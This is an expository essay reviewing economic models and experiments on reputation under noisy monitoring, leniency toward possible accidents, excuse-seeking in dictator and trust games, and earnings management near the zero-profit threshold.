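Online sellers sometimes bribe customers to delete bad reviews, or threaten to sue them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that can erase evidence of its conduct this way. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality and can erase any entry for less than it would have cost to supply high quality. Customers see the remaining entries accurately, but they don't know how many the firm erased or how long it has been in business.

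A clean record is then easy to get, so an honest firm can distinguish itself only by having a long one. Suppose nine firms in ten are honest and firms last 1,000 periods on average. At any time, only about 1 per cent of honest firms have fewer than ten entries. If opportunistic firms never have more than nine, a customer who sees fewer than ten good entries and nothing else should think there is only an 8 per cent chance that the firm is honest.

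An opportunistic firm still has a reason to build a reputation, because customers trust it more as its good record grows. But it can always cheat, erase the evidence and keep its current reputation. It will therefore provide high quality only if another good entry brings a large enough gain to justify the cost, which limits how many entries it will accumulate. When firms live long, customers need many entries before they are convinced.

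These requirements are compatible only if some opportunistic firms give up at the start and leave a breach on their records. Customers never trust them again, so they earn about nothing. Since giving up is one of an opportunistic firm's best options, no other option can be worth much more. Pei proves that if firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm's average payoff is at most (1 − δ)c/δ, where c is the cost of erasing an entry. With δ at 0.99 and c at one half, this is about 0.005, compared with 1 for a trusted firm that supplies high quality. The payoff is this low even if nearly all firms are honest.

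The failure comes from slow learning rather than from noise, and honest firms can't avoid it by showing only part of their records. In Pei's version of the promise game, if too few firms are honest for customers to trust one they know nothing about, no such disclosure policy gives a long-lived opportunistic firm a payoff much above zero. This result depends on customers not knowing the firm's age. If founding dates were public, customers could suspect a ten-year-old business with only ten reviews of hiding others.

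A person can also influence a record without erasing anything. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) models an adviser who warns successive workers that their projects will be difficult. Each worker can use the standard method, which fails exactly when the warning was right and so tests the adviser's judgment, or a more expensive method that succeeds either way and only occasionally produces evidence about the warning. New workers learn the standard method easily by watching their predecessors use it.

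In Lashkery and Lukyanov's equilibrium, the adviser withholds the next project after one test has gone well. The incoming worker then has no chance to learn the standard method, and chooses the expensive one when the adviser starts recommending projects again. Every past result stays public, but new evidence arrives much more slowly. This can protect an adviser with poor judgment for a long time, though the new evidence eventually ends that protection. Lashkery and Lukyanov use a numerical example to show that this can happen, and they assume that nobody can undertake a project once the adviser has withheld it. If a firm's workers could get the same assignment elsewhere, withholding it might not prevent the test.

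## Punishing a breach that may have been an accident

A customer who gets a bad meal must usually decide whether to come back without knowing whether the restaurant was to blame. If customers stay away after every bad meal, careful restaurants lose business over something that wasn't their fault, but careless restaurants lose nothing if customers always forgive. Knowing that a restaurant is the normal type doesn't solve the problem, because customers can make careless restaurants lose business only by reacting to bad meals.

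### Price wars without a culprit

Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 with a model of a cartel. Each member has promised to limit output to keep the price high, and each could profit by secretly selling more. The members can't see one another's output, only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when demand is weak.

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) describes the equilibrium that Green and Porter found. Cartel members hold back output as long as the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then hold back output again.

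No member ever cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The members can work this out, so they know they are punishing one another for bad luck. But if they excused low prices for that reason, each of them could cheat without being punished, and the cartel would collapse.

Economists have looked for this pattern in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, with mixed results. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, a 1994 study by Ellison found that the railroads acted almost like a monopoly, and it identified several events that set off price wars. But the price wars it estimated were too weak to deter cheating. Ellison also found signs of secret price cutting, which never happens in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

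Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published a general analysis of such games in 1990. Aoyagi and Fréchette apply it to two players who can each cooperate or defect, and who see a noisy number that tends to be higher when both cooperate. The players can reach their highest symmetric equilibrium payoff by cooperating until the number falls below some threshold and then defecting forever. A graded response, with mild penalties for slightly low numbers, would not raise this payoff. A slightly low number is weak evidence of a breach, so penalizing it would punish honest players almost as often as cheats. If the players are patient, temporary punishments can sometimes do as well as permanent ones.

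### What deterrence costs an honest firm

In the promise game, let g be the firm's immediate gain from breaking its promise. Let L be the future profit that it loses when a bad signal appears, discounted to today. A firm that keeps its promise gets a bad signal with probability 1 − p, and a firm that breaks it gets one with probability 1 − q. Breaking the promise therefore raises the chance of a bad signal by p − q, and costs the firm (p − q)L on average. The firm keeps its promise only if

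g ≤ (p − q)L

The smallest loss that deters a breach is therefore g/(p − q). Customers can't reserve this loss for cheats, so false alarms cost an honest firm an average of

(1 − p)g / (p − q)

in every period. With g equal to 1, as in the promise game, subtracting this cost from 2 gives the ceiling on a patient firm's payoff that Cripps and colleagues derived.

Suppose p is 0.9, so that an honest firm gets a bad signal about once in ten periods of trust. Customers respond to each one by distrusting the firm for a while. The firm earns 2 in each period of trust and 1 in each period of distrust, when it breaks its promise and customers expect it to. For a very patient firm, the condition gives these results:

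| Chance of a good signal after a breach (q) | Loss that a bad signal must cause | Periods of distrust required | Time an honest firm spends distrusted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 2 | 17% | 1.83 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | 5 | 33% | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | No length is enough | Always | 1.00 |

With q at 0.3, customers trust the firm for ten periods on average and then distrust it for two, so it earns 22 units in twelve periods. Customers lose more than the firm does, because they get 3 units in a period of trust and only 1 in a period of distrust. Their average per period falls from 3 units to 2.67.

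With q at 0.8, each bad signal would have to reduce the firm's payoff by ten units to deter a breach. But an honest firm can expect only about ten periods of trust before the next false alarm, and each is worth just one unit more than a period of distrust. With discounting, even permanent distrust therefore takes away slightly less than ten units. No punishment is large enough, so the firm earns 1, the same as if nobody had ever trusted it.

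The formula also shows that customers gain more from avoiding false alarms than from catching more breaches. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, and customers could improve one of them by five percentage points. Catching more breaches would lower q to 0.75 and raise the ceiling from 1 to 1.33. Avoiding false alarms would raise p to 0.95 and the ceiling to 1.67.

Another way to reduce the damage is to make the penalty a payment to another party. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cite research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The members went to great lengths to share their sales figures, and they transferred profits by selling to one another. A payment can hurt the member who makes it as much as a price war would, but the money goes to another member, so a false alarm redistributes profit instead of destroying it.

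### Whether noise destroys cooperation in practice

Most experiments on this problem use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, a computer ends the game with a fixed probability. If that probability is one in ten, players have as much reason to care about the future as a firm with a δ of 0.9.

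Each player is tempted to cheat, like the firm, and has to judge whether the other has cheated, like the customer. The players are mostly students who earn a few tens of dollars. They generally know how often the signals will be wrong, which a real firm's customers rarely do.

Aoyagi and Fréchette ran one of the first close tests of the theory, with 240 participants at Ohio State University. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points a round and mutual defection 16, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 28. After each round, both players saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The experimenters varied the noise in this number. They also ran one version with no signal, and one in which players saw each other's choices but got a new partner every round.

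In this game, a player earns 9 points more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and 12 points more from a successful breach. Because 12 is a third more than 9, theory predicts that permanent defection can deter a breach only if the breach makes that punishment more than a third more likely. Under low noise, players could choose a threshold such that a breach made the number about seven times as likely to fall below it. Under high noise, a breach raised the chance of falling below any threshold by at most 22 per cent, which is less than the required third.

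In the results below, 0 stands for the payoff from constant mutual defection and 1 for the payoff from constant mutual cooperation.

| Noise in the signal | Highest payoff in theory | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

Players cooperated less when there was more noise, as the theory predicts. With experience, they cooperated more in the versions where theory allows cooperation and less in those where it doesn't. By the last game, 85 per cent cooperated in the first round where theory allows cooperation, compared with 41 per cent where it doesn't. Under high noise, playing repeatedly with the same partner did no better than changing partners every round.

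Players under medium and high noise earned more than the theoretical maximum. This suggests that some of them cooperated even when a breach would have been more profitable. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs that encourage cooperation, which probably explains why even partners who met only once cooperated so much.

In two later experiments, moderate noise did not reduce cooperation. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette kept the expected payoffs the same for 206 participants at New York University and varied only what they could see. Some saw their partner's choices exactly. Others saw signals of those choices that were wrong one time in ten. These signals were either public, so both players saw both, or private, so each player saw only the signal about the other. In the last four games of each session, players cooperated 46 per cent of the time with exact information, 58 per cent with public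 signals and 46 per cent with private ones.

The result for private signals is surprising because such signals make punishment much harder to organise. Suppose a player gets a bad signal about a partner she expects to cooperate, and the partner doesn't know she has seen it. If she defects in response, he will probably mistake her punishment for an unprovoked breach and retaliate, so she may do better to ignore the signal. But if players always ignore bad signals, nothing deters a breach. Theorists have found equilibria that solve this problem, but these equilibria require players to randomise in complicated ways.

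In the experiment reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), the computer created accidents by sometimes reversing a player's move. The partner saw the resulting move but not the intended one. In the main comparison of error rates, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8. Players cooperated 78 per cent of the time with no errors and 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, a difference that could easily be chance. When it reversed one move in eight, cooperation fell to 59 per cent.

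### How much people forgive, and who takes advantage

Cooperation survived partly because players didn't punish every bad signal. In the experiment with public signals, two players who cooperated until the first bad signal about either of them, and then defected forever, would have faced a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm each round. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that such players would keep only 37 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

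Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency in pairs who had both cooperated in every round until one defected, by counting how often the other player still cooperated in the next round. They also estimated how many players were using a strategy of always defecting. The figures below are for the game in which cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost.

| Share of moves reversed | Cooperation | Leniency after a first defection | Players who always defect |
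|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 7% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 5% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 23% |

Players were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident. Many said in a questionnaire that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and had punished only after two or three defections. In a separate task, players divided money with a stranger. Those who gave more were no more lenient in the main game, so leniency seems to have been strategic rather than generous.

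Tolerating a single defection was a good strategy when cooperation was valuable enough. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would do against the mix that players actually used, with one move in eight reversed. The most profitable strategy in use cooperated until the partner defected twice in a row, punished once, and then gave the partner another chance. Players who defected forever after a single defection would have earned about 19 per cent less, and players who always defected about 29 per cent less.

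This changed when cooperation gave the partner only one and a half times what it cost, a ratio at which the game has no equilibrium with any cooperation. Only 29 per cent of players were lenient after a first defection, and an estimated 29 per cent always defected, which was the most profitable strategy.

Lenient players are easy to exploit in principle, since a partner can defect once and let them blame the computer. Some participants described cooperating at first to make a good impression and then defecting, hoping that their partner would think it was an error. But the estimated share of players who cooperated once and then always defected was 2 per cent or less in every version of the game, too small to distinguish from zero.

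One reason may be that such schemes gained very little. In the simulations, the best of them opened with a defection and then behaved like a lenient cooperator. When cooperation was worth four times its cost, this earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best honest strategy in use. The advantage was 0.9 per cent at two and a half times the cost, and about 5 per cent at twice the cost. Players had about eleven partners each and roughly eight rounds with each partner, so they had little chance to discover such small gains. A firm that deals with customers for years has more time to look for them.

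The experiment with public and private signals also found more leniency under noise. An estimated 33 per cent of players used lenient strategies with exact information, 48 per cent with public signals and 51 per cent with private ones, though the differences are not statistically firm. With private signals, about one player in five seemed to keep a running tally and defect only when bad signals outnumbered good ones. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the damage noise does to cooperation.

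The share of players who always defected was 31 per cent with exact information, 19 per cent with public signals and 27 per cent with private ones, so noise did not appear to increase constant defection. This is consistent with the results of Fudenberg and colleagues' high-value game at an error rate of one in sixteen, but not at one in eight, where the share of constant defectors was much higher than with no errors.

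### Seeing intentions and hearing excuses

If players are lenient because they can't tell accidents from breaches, they should behave differently when they can. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested this in *It's the thought that counts*. The computer again reversed one move in eight, but players saw both the move their partner intended and the move that resulted.

| Benefit of cooperation relative to its cost | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
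|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

The percentages show how often players cooperated. When players could see their partners' intentions, they cooperated about as often as they did without errors, even though accidents were as frequent and as harmful as when intentions were hidden. When a partner's intention and move differed, the player's next move matched the intention 82 per cent of the time. Players also used simpler strategies that depended on nothing before the last round. Rand and colleagues infer that players in earlier experiments looked further back because they were trying to work out what their partners had intended.

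When cooperation was worth only one and a half times its cost, an estimated 15 per cent of players held accidental defections against their partner, even though they could see that the partner had meant to cooperate. When it was worth four times its cost, this strategy disappeared, and about 19 per cent of players instead forgave partners who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

Outside the laboratory, people can rarely see intentions but often hear claims about them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, had players send a message with each move saying which move they had chosen. Messages were free, and the partner couldn't check them. The 312 participants played at the University of Nottingham. Cooperating gave the partner either one and a half times or twice what it cost the player, and the computer reversed one move in eight.

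Players' messages were true 68 per cent of the time in the low-benefit game and 78 per cent in the high-benefit game. But these figures include messages from players who cooperated and said so. Players who meant to defect claimed to have cooperated about 40 per cent of the time in both games, and more than half the time when it was their first defection against that partner. Over a session, more than nine players in ten lied at least once.

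Most excuses were false. In the low-benefit game, players honestly tried to cooperate in 20 of every 100 moves, and the computer reversed one in eight of these, causing 2.5 real accidents. In about 32 moves, players defected while claiming to cooperate, and 28 of those defections went through. Only 8 per cent of apparent accidents were therefore real, compared with 24 per cent in the high-benefit game, where more players were trying to cooperate. The error rate was the same in both games, so the credibility of an excuse depended on how many players were honest.

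An excuse still made players more likely to cooperate, at least the first time. In the high-benefit game, when a partner had cooperated two rounds ago and then defected, players went on cooperating 52 per cent of the time if the partner claimed the defection was an accident, and 29 per cent if the partner admitted it was deliberate. When the partner had defected in both rounds and claimed an accident each time, they did so only 16 per cent of the time. In the low-benefit game, the figures were 31, 14 and 7 per cent.

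Lying also worked well in the low-benefit game, where players who always defected and claimed to have cooperated earned an average of 0.39 points a round, more than any other group. Those who always defected and admitted it earned 0.26. In the high-benefit game, constant liars did about as well as cooperators, yet only an estimated 6 per cent of players chose this strategy, compared with 20 per cent in the low-benefit game. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying unpleasant, or that those who defected openly never learned how much better they could do by lying.

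Allowing messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent in the high-benefit game. In the low-benefit game, cooperation fell from 39 to 28 per cent, though the evidence for that fall is weaker. Unverifiable explanations seem to have helped only where players already had a selfish reason to cooperate.

### When observers can prove a breach

Better detection should make cooperation easier, since it widens the gap between p and q and reduces false alarms. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested this at the University of Konstanz. Each player's move produced a public signal that was wrong one time in five. In one group, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same choice, so a cooperator who saw two different signals knew that the partner had defected. A defection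 could still go undetected, because the signals sometimes matched by chance.

Each game lasted at least five rounds, and partners could chat for two minutes before it began. Bao and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperation was possible in equilibrium only when the signals could prove a breach. They expected more cooperation when breaches were provable, but in the last three games the cooperation rate was 78 per cent when they were and 79 per cent when they were not.

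The two groups reached the same level in very different ways. With independent errors, players who had cooperated and then saw signals of a good move by themselves and a bad one by their partner went on cooperating 79 per cent of the time. When the same signals proved a breach, players did so only 33 per cent of the time because, as Bao and colleagues put it, there was "no wiggle room around bad signals".

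With independent errors, an estimated 76 per cent of players cooperated whatever they saw. Their partners could have cheated them at no risk, but only 12 per cent of players always defected. The chat may have helped by letting partners form a connection and care more about each other's earnings, as Bao and colleagues suggest. The game was also just outside the range where theory allows cooperation.

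When signals could prove a breach, the most common strategy, used by an estimated 40 per cent of players, was to cooperate until the signals differed and then defect for the rest of the game. This strategy never punishes a pair who both cooperate. But some players did defect, and their partners' permanent retaliation ended cooperation that a more lenient player might have saved. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points in this group, compared with 9 points in the group whose signals could never prove a breach.

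## Why people act more selfishly when they have an excuse

Players in the repeated games above had a selfish reason to cooperate, but many people also treat others fairly when nobody can punish them. In the dictator game, one person divides money with a stranger who has no say, and many dictators give some away. Economists often took this as evidence that people care about fair outcomes. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether dictators would still be generous if they had an excuse for keeping more.

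### One choice in four versions

In the baseline version, the dictator chose between $5 for each person and $6 for the dictator with $1 for the recipient. Both people knew the payoffs, so a recipient who got $1 knew that the dictator had chosen that split over an equal one. Five of 19 dictators chose the $6.

The other three versions kept this choice but loosened the link between what the dictator did and what the recipient got.

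In the hidden-information version, dictators knew which option paid them $6 and which paid them $5, but not what the recipient would get. Half the time the payoffs were the same as in the baseline. Otherwise the recipient's amounts were swapped, so the $6 option was better for both people. Dictators could click a button for free to find out which payoffs applied. Of the 16 who faced the baseline payoffs, eight never clicked, and all eight took the $6. Only two of the eight who clicked took it. Dictators who didn't look could reasonably defend taking the $6 because either option gave the recipient $3 on average, a defense they might have lost by looking.

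In another version, two dictators shared one recipient. If both chose selfishly, they got $6 each and the recipient got $1. If either chose fairly, all three got $5. Figures in Regner (2016), *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, imply that 65 per cent of these dictators chose selfishly.

In the last version, a computer picked one of the two outcomes at random if the dictator took too long, and the recipient never learned whether the dictator or the computer had decided. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that 7 of the 29 dictators let the time run out, even though they had enough time to choose. Of the other 22, 12 chose selfishly.

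| Version | Dictators who chose selfishly |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Recipient's payoff hidden unless the dictator clicks | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Two dictators | 65% |
| Computer may cut in | 12 of the 22 who chose in time (55%) |

The version with the computer most closely resembles a firm blaming a breach on bad luck. A recipient who gets $1 has reason to suspect the dictator, but the computer may have made the choice. In the hidden-information version, the dictator's excuse is ignorance. With two dictators, a payment of $1 proves that both chose selfishly, so the recipient can't be fooled. Selfish choices probably rose in that version because each dictator felt only partly responsible.

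The version of the experiment most relevant to deniable breaches also has the weakest statistical evidence. A gap as large as the one between 5 of 19 and 12 of 22 would arise by chance about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger if the seven dictators who ran out of time did so on purpose, because 19 of 29 would then have either used the excuse or chosen selfishly.

Taken at face value, the results imply that an excuse led more than a third of all dictators to act selfishly, or about half of those who would have been fair without one. Many of these dictators resembled neither the normal firm nor the committed firm of the reputation models, because they gave up money for a stranger only when their choice was plain to see. People's good conduct in the open is therefore an unreliable guide to how they act when their choices are harder to see.

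### Hiding from others and hiding from oneself

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. If monitoring let the recipient see everything, the dictator could not hide selfish behavior from her but could still find a private excuse for it.

An excuse may help people hide their own selfishness from themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews research that treats self-image as a set of beliefs about one's own traits and values, which people try to protect. In some of the models it covers, people learn what they are like partly from what they do. Taking $6 from a stranger is evidence of selfishness, but weaker evidence if the situation provides another reason for the choice.

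The version with the computer separates the two motives to some extent. Dictators who took the $6 in time knew what they had done, so they could hide their choice only from the recipient. The seven who ran out of time may have been hiding from themselves, though some may just have been slow. If they had cared only about the recipient's opinion, they could have taken the $6 quickly, and the recipient still wouldn't have known who chose. By waiting, they risked the computer choosing $5, which cost them 50 cents on average. The same reasoning applies to hidden information. Recipients didn't learn whether the dictator had looked, so a dictator who wanted only to fool the recipient could have looked first and then chosen selfishly.

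James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim studied excuses that hide selfishness from other people, using a dictator game with an audience. Sometimes chance overrode the dictator's choice and gave the recipient nothing. According to Regner, about 30 per cent of dictators chose selfishly when chance never intervened, and about 70 per cent did when it was likely to. The dictators knew what they had chosen, so the natural explanation is that they were hiding their selfishness from the audience. But the experiment can't rule out that they may also have told themselves their choice hardly mattered.

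Regner and Matthey (2017), in *Actions and the self*, compared two things a person might do to feel good about themselves. They ran a trust game with 128 students, in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. The second player chose an amount to return in each of several scenarios. In one, the repayment was certain to arrive. In others, it had a 10, 20 or, in half of the sessions, 50 per cent chance of failing, in which case the second player kept the money.

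A repayment that may fail costs less on average, so people who repay in order to think well of themselves should offer more in the risky scenarios, while people who want an excuse should offer less. About twice as many players lowered their offers as raised them. The experimenters then told the players they could pick which scenario would apply, and about 40 per cent of those who had been willing to return money picked one in which it might not arrive.

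Some of this behaviour might have simpler explanations. People in the original experiment might have skipped the information because clicking was a bother, because they wanted their money sooner, or because failing to look felt less bad than actively choosing ignorance. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of these differences between looking and not looking. Their 54 students at Emory University opened either a folder marked for revealing the recipient's payoff or one marked for not revealing it, so both choices took the same effort. The students then took cash from an envelope in private, and the experimenters didn't know who had done what.

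The share of selfish choices rose from 22 per cent in the baseline to 78 per cent with hidden information, although there were apparently only nine dictators in each group. Three of the five who looked and saw that their interests conflicted with the recipient's still took the larger payment. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient couldn't be sure they had looked, which would mean they were hiding what they knew from others.

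Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a much larger and more direct test with 6,421 participants. They added control conditions that removed any reason to worry about one's image but changed as little else as possible. If people avoided information only to protect their image, they should have stopped avoiding it under these conditions. Image concerns mattered, but much less than earlier work had suggested. In a 2021 version of the paper, with 4,626 participants, their role was less than half what the usual comparison suggests. So a person who fails to look at unwelcome evidence may well be making an excuse, but inattention or convenience is also a serious possibility.

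### Excuses that rest on a judgment

In an experiment by Snyder and colleagues, people chose whether to watch a film in an empty room or in one where a person in a wheelchair was sitting. They typically chose the empty room when the two rooms were showing different films, but not when both were showing the same one. A preference for one film gave them a reason for their choice that had nothing to do with the wheelchair.

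*A Model of Justification* (2020) uses this experiment to illustrate a general rule: people can act on a reason they would not admit if some acceptable set of tastes would lead to the same choice. The paper explains experiments in which people could gain from a bribe while judging jokes or giving investment advice the same way. A judge can pick the joke that earns the bribe as long as someone judging honestly might find it the funniest, and an adviser can recommend the product that earns the bribe if some reasonable attitude to risk would favour it.

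An excuse of this kind therefore works only where honest people could disagree. In such cases, a single decision is almost no evidence of bias, because an honest person might have made it too. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing many people, or by comparing the judgments people make with and without a stake in the answer.

People can more easily believe what suits them when they don't know the odds. Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010) studied dictators who did not know how likely each outcome of their choices was. According to Regner and Matthey's summary, this uncertainty produced a self-serving bias. A dictator who doesn't know the odds can assume that the recipient will probably do well, because no available fact contradicts this.

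Christine Exley (2015) showed that known odds can also serve as an excuse. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes her design in detail. Exley first found the donation to the American Red Cross (say, $20) that each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. Participants then valued lotteries with a 5 to 95 per cent chance of paying out. Some lotteries would pay the $10 to the participant, and others would pay the $20 to the charity. Participants compared each lottery both with certain money for themselves and with a certain donation.

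Participants treated risk to the charity much like risk to themselves when a lottery and the certain payment offered instead of it went to the same party. Their valuations changed when they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. They valued a risky donation about 10 percentage points lower, as a share of the prize, when they would have to give up their own money for it. For example, a lottery with a $10 prize for the charity might be worth $8 in certain donations but only $7 of the participant's own money. Participants valued a lottery for themselves about 5 points higher when the certain payment would go to the charity. Even a 5 per cent chance that the charity would get nothing reduced giving.

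People can also distort their beliefs about facts to excuse selfishness. In an experiment by Di Tella and colleagues (2015), which Ahumada and colleagues also describe, two players started with ten tokens each. One player, the allocator, could take tokens from the other, the partner, who could secretly accept a side payment that made everyone's tokens worth much less. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two, but partners didn't know which kind they faced, so both kinds of allocator had equally good reason to trust them. Allocators who could take eight were about 33 percentage points more likely to say that their partner had accepted the payment, even though they earned money for a correct answer.

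This result matters most for promises that depend on an assessment. If people come to see the facts in whatever way makes the profitable action acceptable, they may sincerely say they acted in good faith, so asking about their motives would reveal little.

### How well the results hold up

Ahumada and colleagues repeated three of these experiments at the University of Pittsburgh as part of a graduate course. Their hidden-information experiment had 213 participants, compared with 35 in the original, and the recipient was a children's hospital. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points.

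| Excuse and effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information: increase in selfish choices | 36 | 38 |
| Risk to the charity: fall in the value of a donation | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Risk to oneself: rise in the value of one's own lottery | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Own partner's conduct: increase in suspicion | 33 | 23 |
| All partners' conduct: increase in suspicion | 15 | 3 |

The simplest experiment replicated with its full effect. The others found smaller effects in the same direction, and the results for risk to oneself and for suspicion of all partners could easily be due to chance. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that allocators may distort their beliefs only as far as they need to. To justify taking a partner's tokens, an allocator needs to think badly of that partner but not of anyone else in the room.

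In these experiments, participants who used one kind of excuse, such as avoiding information, were no more likely than others to use another, such as exaggerating risk or suspecting a partner. Participants who were selfish even without an excuse were more consistent. If this holds generally, a person who resists one kind of excuse may still use another. But these comparisons used small groups, and participants may have been reluctant to use several excuses in front of the same experimenter.

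Across the wider literature, hidden information reduces generosity less than it did in the original experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. It found that 40 per cent of participants avoided information that was easy to get, close to the share in the original experiment. But generous behaviour fell by only 15.6 percentage points, less than half the fall that Dana and colleagues found.

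The preprint *Wigglers and the Willing* tests whether people take more for themselves when they have plausible deniability, and measures how much they take. Participants in Colombia (376) and the United States (274) made choices affecting themselves and another person, both with and without plausible deniability, and choices affecting only two other people. Many participants, though not a majority, used the deniability to take more, but the extra amounts were small in dollar terms, especially in the United States. About a third chose the same way in all three situations. Two further samples, of 288 and 353 people, conceptually replicated the results.

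The original game offered only an all-or-nothing choice, so its results can't separate how many people use an excuse from how much they take when they do. Anyone who wanted a little more had to gain one dollar at a cost of four dollars to the recipient. When people can choose how much to take, many could therefore use an excuse and still do limited harm.

### When the other person has trusted first

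A firm that has made a promise might find excuses less tempting than the dictator in a dictator game does, because customers have relied on the promise, whereas the dictator owes the recipient nothing.

Van der Weele and colleagues tested the idea with 256 participants in Frankfurt. In their trust game, the first player could send 10 or 20 units of money, which the experimenters tripled, and the second player could return either two thirds of the tripled sum or nothing. Half of the participants played with a computer that might cut in and choose for them, much as in the original dictator experiment. The share of second players who kept everything was almost the same with the computer (61 per cent) as without it (62.5 per cent). The computer also made no difference in a second game, where participants could pay to punish someone who had taken money from them. Across both games, participants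 let the computer decide only 2 of 256 choices. Van der Weele and colleagues concluded that people's desire to return a favour is more robust than their generosity to strangers.

Regner found the opposite with 202 participants in Jena. He kept the payoffs of the original dictator game, in euros, but let the first player decide whether to trust the second or settle for €2 each. Without an excuse, only 1 of 16 second players chose selfishly. When a computer might cut in before they chose, 8 of the 20 who chose in time were selfish, and the computer cut in on another four. When two second players shared the decision, 9 of 20 chose selfishly.

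He also tried a version that matches the noisy promise game exactly. The computer overrode half the choices and picked either outcome with equal probability. A fair choice led to the fair outcome 75 per cent of the time and a selfish choice led to it 25 per cent of the time, so p is 0.75 and q is 0.25. Six of 16 second players chose selfishly.

Regner offers an explanation for the disagreement. In most such experiments, between a fifth and two fifths of people stay fair even with an excuse. Fewer than two fifths of second players in Frankfurt returned money in the first place, so nearly all of them may have been people of this kind. If so, the Frankfurt result is weak evidence about people who would keep a promise in the open but break it when they have an excuse.

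The effect in Jena was also fragile. When participants played again in new roles, selfish choices rose to 3 of 16 among those without an excuse. The figure was 5 of 18 when a computer might cut in, and only 1 of 16 when the computer overrode half of all choices. Regner thinks the first round may have influenced the second, or that excuses may lose their appeal as people get used to them. Which explanation is right matters because a firm faces the same temptation many times.

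### From individuals to organisations

Most of these participants were students who could gain a few dollars at a stranger's expense. Larger sums would make an excuse more valuable, but would also make it harder for people to tell themselves the choice was unimportant. The experiments don't vary the stakes enough to show which effect is stronger.

Some features of organisations probably make excuses easier to find. Employees often share a decision, as in the versions with two dictators, so each can feel only partly responsible. Managers can also delegate, and Regner cites five studies in which dictators who could pass responsibility to someone else behaved more selfishly. If employees' beliefs shift in their own favour, as the allocators' did, a company could reach a convenient conclusion without anyone in it lying.

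Other features of companies may make excuses harder to use. The participants made their choices alone and never had to defend them, whereas employees may have to justify theirs in writing to colleagues who know the subject, some of whom may have nothing to gain from the convenient answer. An excuse that satisfies one person in private might not convince those colleagues, unless they all benefit from accepting it.

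## How organisations use discretion near a threshold

When a company reports a tiny profit, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether it made one or its accountants chose estimates that avoided a loss. But researchers can detect such choices by comparing the thousands of figures that companies publish, much as they exposed excuses in the laboratory by comparing many people.

Suppose companies make honest errors when they estimate their profits, and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Some companies that made a small loss will report a small profit, and about as many will make the opposite mistake. The number of companies reporting just above zero should then nearly equal the number reporting just below it, even if the errors are large, because honest errors don't depend on where zero is. If companies raise their estimates to avoid reporting a loss, small losses become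 scarce and small profits become unusually common. Economists call this pattern bunching.

This one-sidedness test needs many cases. If honest close calls are independent and equally likely to go either way, three in a row will favour the company one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. The test also can't identify individual companies, since many of the small profits are real.

### Too few small losses

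Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Companies also reported unusually few small falls in earnings and unusually many small rises.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, explain why the effect appears so close to the threshold. The benefits of reporting a profit, such as better terms from lenders and suppliers, are about the same whether the company earned it or hid a loss, but the cost of hiding a loss rises with its size. Only companies with small enough losses find it worthwhile to hide them.

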